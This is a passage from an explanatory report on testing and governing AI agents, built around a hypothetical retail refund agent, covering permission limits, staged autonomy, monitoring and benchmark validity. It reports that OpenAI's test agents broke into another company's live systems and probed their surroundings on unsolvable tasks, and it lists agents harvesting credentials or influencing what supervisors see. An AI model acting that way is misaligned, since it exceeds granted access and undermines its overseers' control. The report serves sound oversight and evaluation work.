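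Testing the tools one at a time takes much less work but can miss the dangers of combining them. OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into routes that someone assessing each one separately may not see. In the shop, one tool might change a delivery address and another might send a replacement for a lost parcel. Each is fairly harmless alone, but with both, the agent could send a new television to anyone who knows another customer's order number.

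The number of tools is a poor measure of reach, though. OpenAI's test environment could include a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Four tools make only six pairs, yet these agents reached another company's live systems. A command line alone can run almost any program, while a function that looks up one order can do very little. Replacing the command line with ten such functions would increase the number of pairs but greatly reduce the agent's reach.

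An evaluator can also start from the harms, which for the retailer are mainly losses of money, goods, customer data or records. Most pairs of tools can't cause any of these losses, so the evaluator can concentrate on the few that can. But this method misses any route to harm that nobody has thought of, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that a highly capable model might find one.

Another option is to give a capable agent all 20 tools at once and instruct it to cause one of the harms. The agent then searches the combinations, so the evaluator doesn't need to list them. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continually use their own agents to attack their defences in this way. If the attack fails, how much that should reassure the owner depends on the agent's skill and computing budget. A failed attack by a weak model tells the owner little about what next year's model could do.

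### Cutting the reach to fit the tests

The main reply to the objection that an agent can reach too much to test is that its owner can cut its permissions until what remains is small enough to test. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research about losing control of AI systems, recommend this approach partly because researchers still understand models' capabilities and inclinations poorly. An owner has much more control over an agent's access than over its capabilities and inclinations.

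They distinguish affordances from permissions. The refund tool is an affordance, and the $100 limit on its use is a permission. Owners should first ask whether the task needs the affordance. They should then consider every action it could enable, including harmful ones, and restrict permissions to the minimum the task requires. OpenAI's software service shows why the second step matters. It was meant to install packages, but it also had an internet connection.

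Going from 20 tools to six reduces the number of possible pairs of tools from 190 to 15 and the number of sets of three from 1,140 to 20. Limiting what each tool can do may help even more. Suppose the refund tool pays only the card the customer paid with, only once per order, and no more than $2,000 a day. As long as those limits hold, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 a day through the tool, whatever the agent does. The owner still has to know how often the agent pays the wrong refunds, but the worst case now depends on a few lines of ordinary code, which are far easier to test than an agent.

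The limits might not hold. OpenAI also trusted the limits on its agents. The company now advises using several independent controls for each purpose, in case one fails. The retailer could keep the daily limit in the refund tool and also pay refunds from a separate account that never holds more than $2,000. OpenAI also warns that gaps often appear by accident, for example through several unrelated changes over a few weeks. So an owner who tested the limits in March would have to test them again in June, even if nobody had changed the agent.

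In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, Sabin (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. That is a reason to keep testing what the agent is inclined to do, as well as limiting what it can do.

Cutting the agent's permissions makes some customers wait for valid refunds. If the shop has 60 valid refunds of $45 on a busy day after Christmas, totaling $2,700, the agent can pay 44 of them before it reaches its daily limit, and the other 16 customers have to wait for staff. Customers whose original card has expired have to wait on any day. The owner can raise the limit, but that also raises the worst possible loss.

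People also disagree about which permissions are necessary. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology site The Stack that the agents' access to OpenAI's software service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says that some of its tests needed browsing or software packages, and that its controls balanced usefulness against the threat as it then understood it. After the incident, it tightened those controls and accepted that research would be slower as a result.

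Removing a permission can also encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents also became more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked.

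The retailer could create the same conditions by accident. If the agent's instructions say to resolve every complaint, and the owner then removes the tool for tracing parcels, the agent has a job it can't finish and a reason to look for another way to get access. An owner who removes a tool should also change the instructions so that the agent can pass the case to staff, and the tests should count passing it on as a correct result. The tests should also include some requests that the agent has no permitted way to resolve, and check what else it tried before it gave up.

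## The case for extending autonomy in stages

Customers will make requests that the retailer never thought to test, and some will try new tricks. People who favour staged autonomy conclude that no test before release is enough. They would start the agent with little autonomy and extend it step by step as it builds a good record in real work.

Six cybersecurity agencies say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that security tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reflect real conditions. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting company Capgemini, similarly says that sandboxes, which are sealed-off copies of live systems, can't reproduce how users' behaviour and workflows change.

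Extending autonomy in stages still requires tests. An agent that fails the retailer's refund cases shouldn't deal with customers at any stage. The owner uses tests to decide whether the agent may start work, then uses its record to decide how much autonomy to give it.

The World Economic Forum compares this process to taking on a new employee, but only loosely, because an agent has no reputation to protect. A more important difference here is that the retailer can replace an agent's model overnight and leave all its permissions in place, whereas a clerk who had a good first year is still the same person in the second.

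### One cycle with the refund agent

The retailer could take the agent through five stages. The limits and thresholds are invented.

| Stage | What the agent does | What staff do | Gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads live requests and records what it would do | Handle every request without seeing the agent's answer | Few errors when a manager reviews the disagreements |
| Propose | Recommends a decision | Decide and pay | Few corrections on the type of refund in question |
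| Act with approval | Prepares each payment, which the harness holds | Approve or reject it | No misdirected or repeated payments, even when the payment system fails |
| Act within limits | Pays simple returns alone, up to $100 each and $2,000 a day | Check a sample afterwards and handle the rest | Fewer than one error in 40 in a random sample |
| Act and report | Pays every type of refund that has passed the earlier gates | Read reports and check a smaller sample | None, but the owner reviews the permission regularly |

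Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 40 of 400 requests in the observe stage. A manager reviews those 40 without knowing who gave which answer, and finds the agent wrong in 25 and the staff wrong in 15. The agent's known error rate is 25 in 400, or about 6%. The true rate may be higher, because the manager doesn't review requests where both made the same mistake. An error rate of 6% is too high for an agent that pays customers, but it may be acceptable for one that only makes recommendations.

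The owner also can't learn from observation what the agent would have asked about the broken lamp, because the agent is reading a conversation that the customer had with a clerk.

In the propose stage, the harness should save each recommendation before anyone edits it. Otherwise the owner sees only the combined work of the agent and the staff. Suppose staff correct 4 of 300 recommendations on simple returns and 26 of 300 on harder cases. If staff catch all the agent's mistakes, its error rate is 1.3% on simple returns and 8.7% on harder cases. The owner could move simple returns to the next stage and leave the harder cases where they are. One agent can therefore be at different stages for different types of task.

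When the agent starts to prepare payments, it can make mistakes that were impossible before, such as choosing the wrong order or paying again after a timeout. Staff made the payments themselves in the propose stage, so even a perfect record from that stage is no evidence that the agent will avoid these mistakes. Timeouts may be too rare to occur during the approval stage, so the owner should deliberately cause some in a copy of the payment system.

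Acting within limits is the first stage at which the agent's mistakes reach customers without a human check, so the harness has to enforce those limits. The number of clean cases needed to pass each gate depends on the error rate the owner can accept.

In the last stage, the daily report should come from the payment system's records, not from the agent's own summary. Some types of refund may never reach this stage. Staff should continue to decide the harder cases if the agent keeps getting 8.7% of them wrong.

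### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once staff stop approving payments, the owner needs another way to find mistakes. Complaints mostly reveal underpayments, because customers who receive too much usually don't complain. A random sample avoids this bias. Checking 100 out of 1,000 refunds costs $100 at $1 each, and if 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, the sample will contain two of them on average. The owner can also check every unusually large refund, but has to count those separately from the random sample.

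The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring an agent's tool calls and changes to its privileges as well as its outputs. They also advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and comparing what an agent reports with what the system recorded. The World Economic Forum lists behaviours that should lead to immediate containment, including collecting unusual data or credentials and trying to influence what supervisors see.

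A single event is enough to revoke a permission if the agent uses a password nobody gave it or pays the same refund twice. The harness can then block further payments within seconds. A rise in the error rate calls for more patience, because one bad week in a small sample may be chance. The owner could double the sample and require human approval again if the second result is also bad.

Restoring approval requires people who can do the work. If the retailer has moved its refund staff to other jobs, nobody may be available to approve 1,000 refunds a month. The World Economic Forum therefore wants organisations to rehearse, before the agent goes live, pausing it, revoking its access and returning the work to people.

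Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes who authorises an action from whether anyone can reverse it. Once a customer has spent a gift card, staff can't recover it, whether the agent or a manager approved it. That is a good reason to extend autonomy first to actions that staff can easily reverse, such as reserving a replacement item in the warehouse.

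A low stage of autonomy limits the damage an agent can do only if the agent's access is also limited. PocketOS, for example, lost its live database to an agent doing routine work.

### When the model, tools or tasks change

An agent's track record reflects a particular model, harness, set of tools and range of tasks. Changing any of them makes the record less informative. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model can break an agent's workflow because developers have fitted the instructions and harness to the old model's behaviour. Some of the teams interviewed for the paper keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

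The retailer could do the same. After rerunning the refund cases, the owner puts the new model in the observe stage while the old one keeps working, and compares how the two models answer the same requests.

Other changes may need a smaller reduction in autonomy. If the owner adds a tool for sending replacement items, staff can approve every use of that tool while the agent continues to refund simple returns on its own. If the return period grows from 30 to 60 days, the agent needs approval only for items that customers return after day 30. The owner also has to test any new tool together with the old ones.

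Frequent model upgrades complicate this approach. If passing every gate takes six months and the retailer changes models every three months, an agent that starts from the beginning each time will never reach the last stage. Saved requests help, because a new model can work through thousands of them in a day. However, they have the same limitation as the observe stage, because the customers in them can't answer new questions.

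Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that adjusts permissions whenever the evidence behind them changes. The owner sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do, and the software calculates how much of it the current evidence supports. Evidence counts only if it passes two checks:

E\* = {e in E : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)}

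E is all the available evidence, E\* is the part that still counts, t is the time, and X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. E\* supports claims such as "the agent gets fewer than one simple return in 40 wrong", and the owner's policy determines which permissions follow from those claims, up to the ceiling.

The second check is the more original one. Suppose the agent got 98% of simple returns right under the 30-day rule. That result is still valid after the retailer extends the limit to 60 days, but it doesn't apply to an item returned on day 45. The software would require approval for such items until someone supplied new evidence, then restore the agent's permission to handle them. In Shajari's own example, a market crash takes a trading agent outside the conditions in which it was tested. The software could then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for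 each trade or let it only make recommendations, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The proposal also covers actions already waiting in a queue. Each set of permissions has a version number. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and its limit falls before the order goes out, the permissions move to version 42 and a final checkpoint rejects the order. Without that checkpoint, a $90 refund queued overnight could go out in the morning even though the owner had since cut the limit to $50.

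Shajari built a prototype and tested it only in trading, with a simulated broker. In the test scenarios, the prototype reduced and restored permissions, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. This shows that the software can follow its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses in a real market. Someone also has to record what each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody notes that the 98% result assumed a 30-day limit, the agent will keep its permission after the policy changes.

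### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate their five levels with a single request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

As an operator, the user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by summarising a report. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, but may be unable to edit the agent's work directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

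The roles describe ways to design an agent, and not every agent should progress through them. According to the paper, the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions it gives are closed environments and work so complex that involving a user would introduce errors.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, along with an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company, would run private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent or its environment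 changed, though a minor update could go through faster.

A certificate would show the retailer how much the agent involves its user but not how well it handles refunds. An agent could stop for approval before every payment and still propose the wrong amount. Certificates also depend on the agent's environment, so a developer serving a thousand shops might need many certificates, or one that covers only what the shops have in common.

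"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a required score. Suppose the required score is 90%, and the agent scores 82% alone, 86% with the user as an approver and 93% with the user as a consultant. It would then be placed at the consultant level. This fits awkwardly with the idea that developers choose an agent's autonomy, because the evaluation measures how much help the agent needs. An agent that scores 95% alone would count as fully autonomous even if its developer had built it to ask for approval.

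*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels to sort agents by risk. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work. Other recent papers have their own scales. *AI-GRACE* (2026) numbers its levels from 0 to 4, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five levels based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume. Shajari's trading profile has A0 (observe), A1 (recommend), A2 (act after approval), A3 (act within limits) and A4 (also delegate work to other agents).

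| Scheme | Acts with approval | Acts alone within limits | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-GRACE* | 2 | 3 | 4: coordinates broader tasks under supervision |
| Shajari | A2 | A3 | A4: also delegates |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | A3, with some exceptions | A4 | A5: holds delegated authority |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level 4, for consequential actions | Level 4, for other actions | Level 5: runs without the user |

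"Level 4" means little unless the speaker names the scale. An agent that needs approval for every payment could be at level 4 on one scale and level 2 on another.

A0 to A3 closely match the first four stages of the refund example. The last stages differ because the retailer's reduces checking, while A4 lets the agent hand work to other agents, which may have no record of their own. The World Economic Forum would limit that risk by letting a second agent do only what both it and the agent that called it have permission to do.

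A good record may not be enough for an agent to move up a level. *AI-GRACE* requires three things, none of which can substitute for another: technical evidence, permission under the relevant laws, contracts and policies, and a decision by an accountable person to accept the remaining risk.

### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies and the World Economic Forum

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Continuous evaluation should inform decisions to expand what the agent may do, or to reduce it after failures.

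The agencies want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They would require approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The agent's earlier good record would not have protected the company, because the attacker was now directing the agent.

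Some of the agencies' advice is stricter than staged autonomy usually is. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should prevent an agent approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. A retailer that followed this strictly might give its agent more autonomy over $20 returns but never hand it disputes, however good its record. The agencies also say that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containing risk and reversing mistakes over efficiency.

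After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". Confidence and assurance should be treated separately, because people can become confident in an agent without testing it.

The World Economic Forum offers a form for recording the decision, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation fills in one profile for each deployment, so the same agent would need separate profiles for refunds and for purchasing. Its seven sections cover:

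- the agent's identity and scope
- the workflow, users, systems and data
- permitted, conditional and prohibited actions
- the controls that enforce those limits
- test evidence and the "promotion gates" for wider autonomy
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- approvals and the dates or events that require a new review

The organisation completes the form in three phases (design, preparation and live operation) and must meet set conditions before moving to the next. The agent starts with conservative settings, and any expansion requires new evidence and signatures from the people accountable for the deployment and its risks. The organisation also holds a review when the agent's tools, scope or authority change, when its behaviour drifts, or when an incident occurs.

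The profile calls for evidence of value as well as safety, and suggests limits on what the agent may spend on computing. But the organisation sets the thresholds, so an owner could complete every section and still choose one that is far too easy to meet. The profile is most useful for making that choice visible, since someone has to write down the threshold and sign it.

The agencies' guidance is official and current, and the World Economic Forum presents its profile as an early step towards a standard. Autonomy certificates, continuous authorization and the numbered scales are proposals. Simpler parts of staged autonomy are already in everyday use, such as approval prompts, read-only access and limits on how long an agent runs.

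### What companies do

Pan and colleagues studied those practices between April and November 2025. They surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems that were in production or being piloted. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and 6 being piloted.

In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Human evaluation was the most common way to check results, at 74%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 75% had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions of the agent.

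Respondents could skip questions, so the figures on steps cover 60 systems, while the 74% figure for human evaluation covers only 31. Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as relying primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several answers, and 52% of respondents also used a language model as a judge. The 74% therefore shows how many teams used human evaluation more clearly than how many relied mainly on it.

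The interviews include several examples of limited autonomy. One agent investigates faults in live software and writes reports, but can't change the software. Others make changes only in a sandbox, where automatic checks run before anything reaches the live system. Many teams release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the main sequence of steps in advance.

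These practices resemble the early stages of the refund example, but the study doesn't show that the teams had gates or planned to extend autonomy later. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may remain a deliberate part of the design. They studied mostly successful deployments, found partly through their own professional networks. Without a comparable group of failures, the data can't show whether the limits caused the success. The survey is also more than a year old, and today's agents may run longer.

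### Does caution waste capability?

Starting with staff approval wastes money if the agent is already good enough to work without it. Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 simple returns a month, at the same $1 per staff check and $40 per uncaught mistake as before. If the agent gets 1% wrong, its unchecked mistakes cost $400 a month, while checking every return costs $1,000, so each month of unnecessary approval wastes $600.

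If the agent gets 8% of returns wrong, unchecked mistakes cost $3,200 a month, and dropping approval too early loses a net $2,200. If these were the only two possibilities and the owner had to decide on all 1,000 returns at once, dropping approval would pay only if the owner were at least 79% sure the agent was the good one. The owner can find out more cheaply by leaving only 100 returns unchecked in the first month, which saves $60 if the agent is good and loses $220 if it isn't. Staff can then audit those returns to see which it was.

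Anthropic argues that people give agents too little autonomy. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Most periods of uninterrupted work lasted under a minute, but the longest 0.1% also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

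Anthropic warns that its Claude Code figures aren't directly comparable with METR's time horizon, though the comparison makes the overhang look enormous. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's working periods started at about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, whereas Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. An agent might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes. METR's tests also involved no human interaction and no real consequences, and a 50% success rate wouldn't justify letting an agent pay refunds unchecked.

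The staff figures are better evidence of an overhang because they measure success as well as independence. But a Claude model judged whether each task had succeeded, and the work was software development at the company that makes the agent. Programmers can test code and undo changes before release, whereas a retailer may never recover the money from a wrong refund.

The rise in automatic approval is weaker evidence, because it could happen without the agent making fewer errors. Users' trust can grow even if the agent hasn't passed any gate. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic notes that some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped after ten.

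Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Harder tasks could also explain some of the difference. Anthropic uses this finding to argue against rules that require human approval of every action. Staged autonomy doesn't need such a rule, because it drops routine approval in its later stages, but it requires evidence before doing so.

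The working periods lengthened smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability alone doesn't determine autonomy. It may also mean that people trusted each new model as they had the last, without testing it, though an average over so many users could hide some users who did test it.

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 instead examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work.

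An owner who suspects an overhang can test for it by having the agent record what it would decide on refunds for damaged goods while staff continue to handle them. A manager can then review the cases where the agent and staff disagree. If the agent's error rate is well below one in 40, the approval step probably costs more than it saves, and the owner can start moving those refunds through the remaining gates.

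## Do higher scores mean better work in use?

Suppose the refund agent runs on a model that scores 84% on a customer-service benchmark, and the owner can replace it with one that scores 90%. The best test of whether customers would get fewer wrong refunds would be to run a dozen models with known scores in the same shop, check a random sample of each one's refunds, and compare the error rates with the scores. Published studies only approximate that experiment. In the largest, thousands of programmers used agents for their own work and some rated the results, but it compared only three models. Other researchers have replaced a benchmark's simulated customers with people, or repeated the same tasks to see how consistently agents perform.

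### Programmers' ratings of three models

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied more than 15,000 people who used the coding agent OpenHands over about 36,000 sessions. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, the user could give it one to five stars. Users rated about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in all. The platform randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent, so users' choice of model can't explain differences between versions.

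Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 5.86%, and to GPT-5 by 7.83%. With human ratings alone, the 95% interval for the first result ran from −3.95% to 11.78%, which includes zero. Chen and colleagues narrowed it to between 1.99% and 8.06% by training a model to predict ratings for the unrated sessions and correcting its predictions against the real ratings.

They then sorted the rated conversations into seven types of work, such as writing tests or fixing bugs, and matched each type with a benchmark. They report that the correlation between the change in benchmark score and the change in ratings was 0.66 from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, but −0.11 from Claude 4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude 4 for four of the seven types of work. Scores and ratings differed most for writing programs from scratch,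 where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher but its ratings were 17.9% lower.

The negative correlation is less reliable than it looks. The paper reports it as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in a table, but the seven pairs of figures in that table yield about +0.30. The same calculation for the two Claude models yields 0.63, close to the published 0.66. Seven pairs are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if −0.11 is right, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.80 to 0.70, and the interval for 0.66 runs from −0.18 to 0.94. The study therefore doesn't show that benchmarks predicted ratings for one upgrade but not the other. In both comparisons, ratings and benchmark scores moved in the same direction for four of the seven types of work.

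Ratings also measure satisfaction, which isn't the same as correct work. GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, so the wait may have annoyed users. But users also saved 16% fewer code changes to their shared projects when working with GPT-5, which suggests they found its work less useful. These users were present to steer the agent, while the refund decision depends on how an agent performs without steering. An agent that people like working with could be worse at that.

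One result supports relying on general scores. Switching the model changed ratings by 6% to 8%, while showing users the agent's plan changed them by 3.1%, and a cheaper way of managing the agent's memory made no clear difference. An owner with time for only one improvement might reasonably choose to switch the model.

All three models date from 2025. Hong's trial for Epoch AI used much stronger models, and they still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A record score therefore doesn't guarantee work of a given standard, though weaker models might have done worse.

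### Replacing simulated customers with people

Customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench use a language model to play the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed the model playing the customer while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A retailer could mistake a nine-point gap like this for a difference between two agents.

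Seshadri and colleagues then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, on which the agent had succeeded with simulated customers 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, an average of 50%. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points less. Comparing that result with the earlier 67.0% to 75.9% would overstate the drop, because those figures cover a different set of tasks.

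Results differed more at individual levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time. Some of the first gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They measured difficulty with five runs, and an agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Chance explains the second gap less well, though each level contains only three tasks.

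The agent's success rate also varied with the customer's dialect. It succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not show these differences, and a shop with a good average could still be serving some of its customers badly.

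GPT-4o is an old model, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with GPT-5.2 as the agent. In that study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than people. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

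The gap depends on which model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with each simulator to its success rates with people. The rates differed by an average of 0.096 for GPT-4o and 0.172 for the newer GPT-5.1, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 0.081. So a retailer that picks its simulator carefully can get results almost as close to those from people as a second group of people would produce, even though the simulated customers don't sound like people.

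The researchers also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as passes. An owner can't fully rely on either standard. A customer who gets a refund on day 45 under a 30-day policy will be pleased, a customer whose claim the agent correctly refuses may report a failure, and the benchmark contains faulty tasks. But if the two standards disagree this often, a rise in one may not show up in the other.

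These studies each measured success with people for only one agent. They show that a score can change when an agent serves real customers, but not whether the better of two agents would stay better. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents widely, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking stays the same.

No standard discount can be applied to scores from simulated users, because simulated users are sometimes harder to work with than people. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash planned delivery routes, staff rosters and similar work for an operator who knew facts missing from the records. Across 22 tasks, the agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of runs with a simulated operator and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, the plan was still unworkable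 in 6.1% of runs with the simulated operator and 7.6% of sessions with people. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated operator's replies.

Their other finding, that models plan much worse when they have to ask for missing facts, is more worrying for anyone relying on benchmarks with complete instructions. On the full set of 43 tasks, four leading models produced unworkable first plans 5% to 28% of the time when they had every fact, and 58% to 98% of the time when they had to ask for some. They discovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, only slightly more than the 32% to 41% of similar facts that made no difference. The operator could answer only questions about a specific object, whereas a helpful dispatcher would probably volunteer more. Even so, a refund agent could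 decide every fully described case correctly and still fail to ask when the broken lamp arrived.

### Accuracy and reliability

An agent can also succeed more often without becoming more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from average success using four ideas from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

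| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much its cost and running time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, as a share of normal success |
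| Robustness | Environment | Success when data formats change, as a share of normal success |
| Robustness | Prompts | Success when someone rewords the request, as a share of normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether it succeeds 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result, subtracted from 1 |
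| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild its violations are when they occur |

The formula for outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. If p is 0.9, the task's consistency is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. If p is 0.5, it is 0. An agent that always fails a task gets 1, the same as an agent that always passes it.

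An agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency, and its owner can plan around predictable failure. Suppose two agents each succeed on half of the refund cases. The first always gets simple returns right and missing parcels wrong, so its consistency is 1, and the harness can send every missing parcel to staff. The second has an even chance of success on every case, so its consistency is 0, and staff would have to check everything it does.

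The metric adds less as success rises. The average of a set of squares can't be smaller than the square of their average, so an agent that succeeds 97.5% of the time must have a consistency of at least 0.95², or about 0.90. An agent that meets the retailer's standard of one error in 40 is therefore fairly consistent already. At 60% success, by contrast, consistency could be almost anything from 0.04 up. (Measured consistency also tends to be slightly too high when there are few runs. With five runs, a task whose true success rate is 0.9 comes out at 0.71 on average.)

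Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks in one section of the general-assistant benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped another 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each agent ran each task five times under normal conditions, and again with reworded requests, altered data formats and deliberate faults. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

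Over those two years, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents became better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they hardly improved in consistency or in discrimination, the ability to tell their successes from their failures. On GAIA, some of the latest models were worse at discrimination. A retailer that wants the agent to pass doubtful cases to staff depends on this ability. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

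Newer models have not changed the result so far. The study includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were recent in mid-2026. The latest models handled rewording somewhat better, but many of the 15 models were still sensitive to it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for them.

Part of the slow rise comes from how the metrics work. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling faults and changed data formats, so those scores had little room to rise. The robustness metrics are also ratios. If an agent's success rises from 50% to 80% on ordinary requests and from 40% to 64% on reworded ones, its robustness stays at 0.8, even though customers who phrase their requests unusually get much better service. The study is therefore good evidence that accuracy and reliability differ, but not that higher-scoring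 agents serve customers no better.

The safety results are more direct evidence that higher general scores mean better work in use. The most capable models from each company had the highest compliance scores, and serious violations were rare. A language model judged the violations, and 26 airline tasks are too few to learn much about rare violations from. Still, an owner who upgrades to a stronger model has some reason to expect it to break fewer rules and finish more tasks.

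### Old models in a better harness

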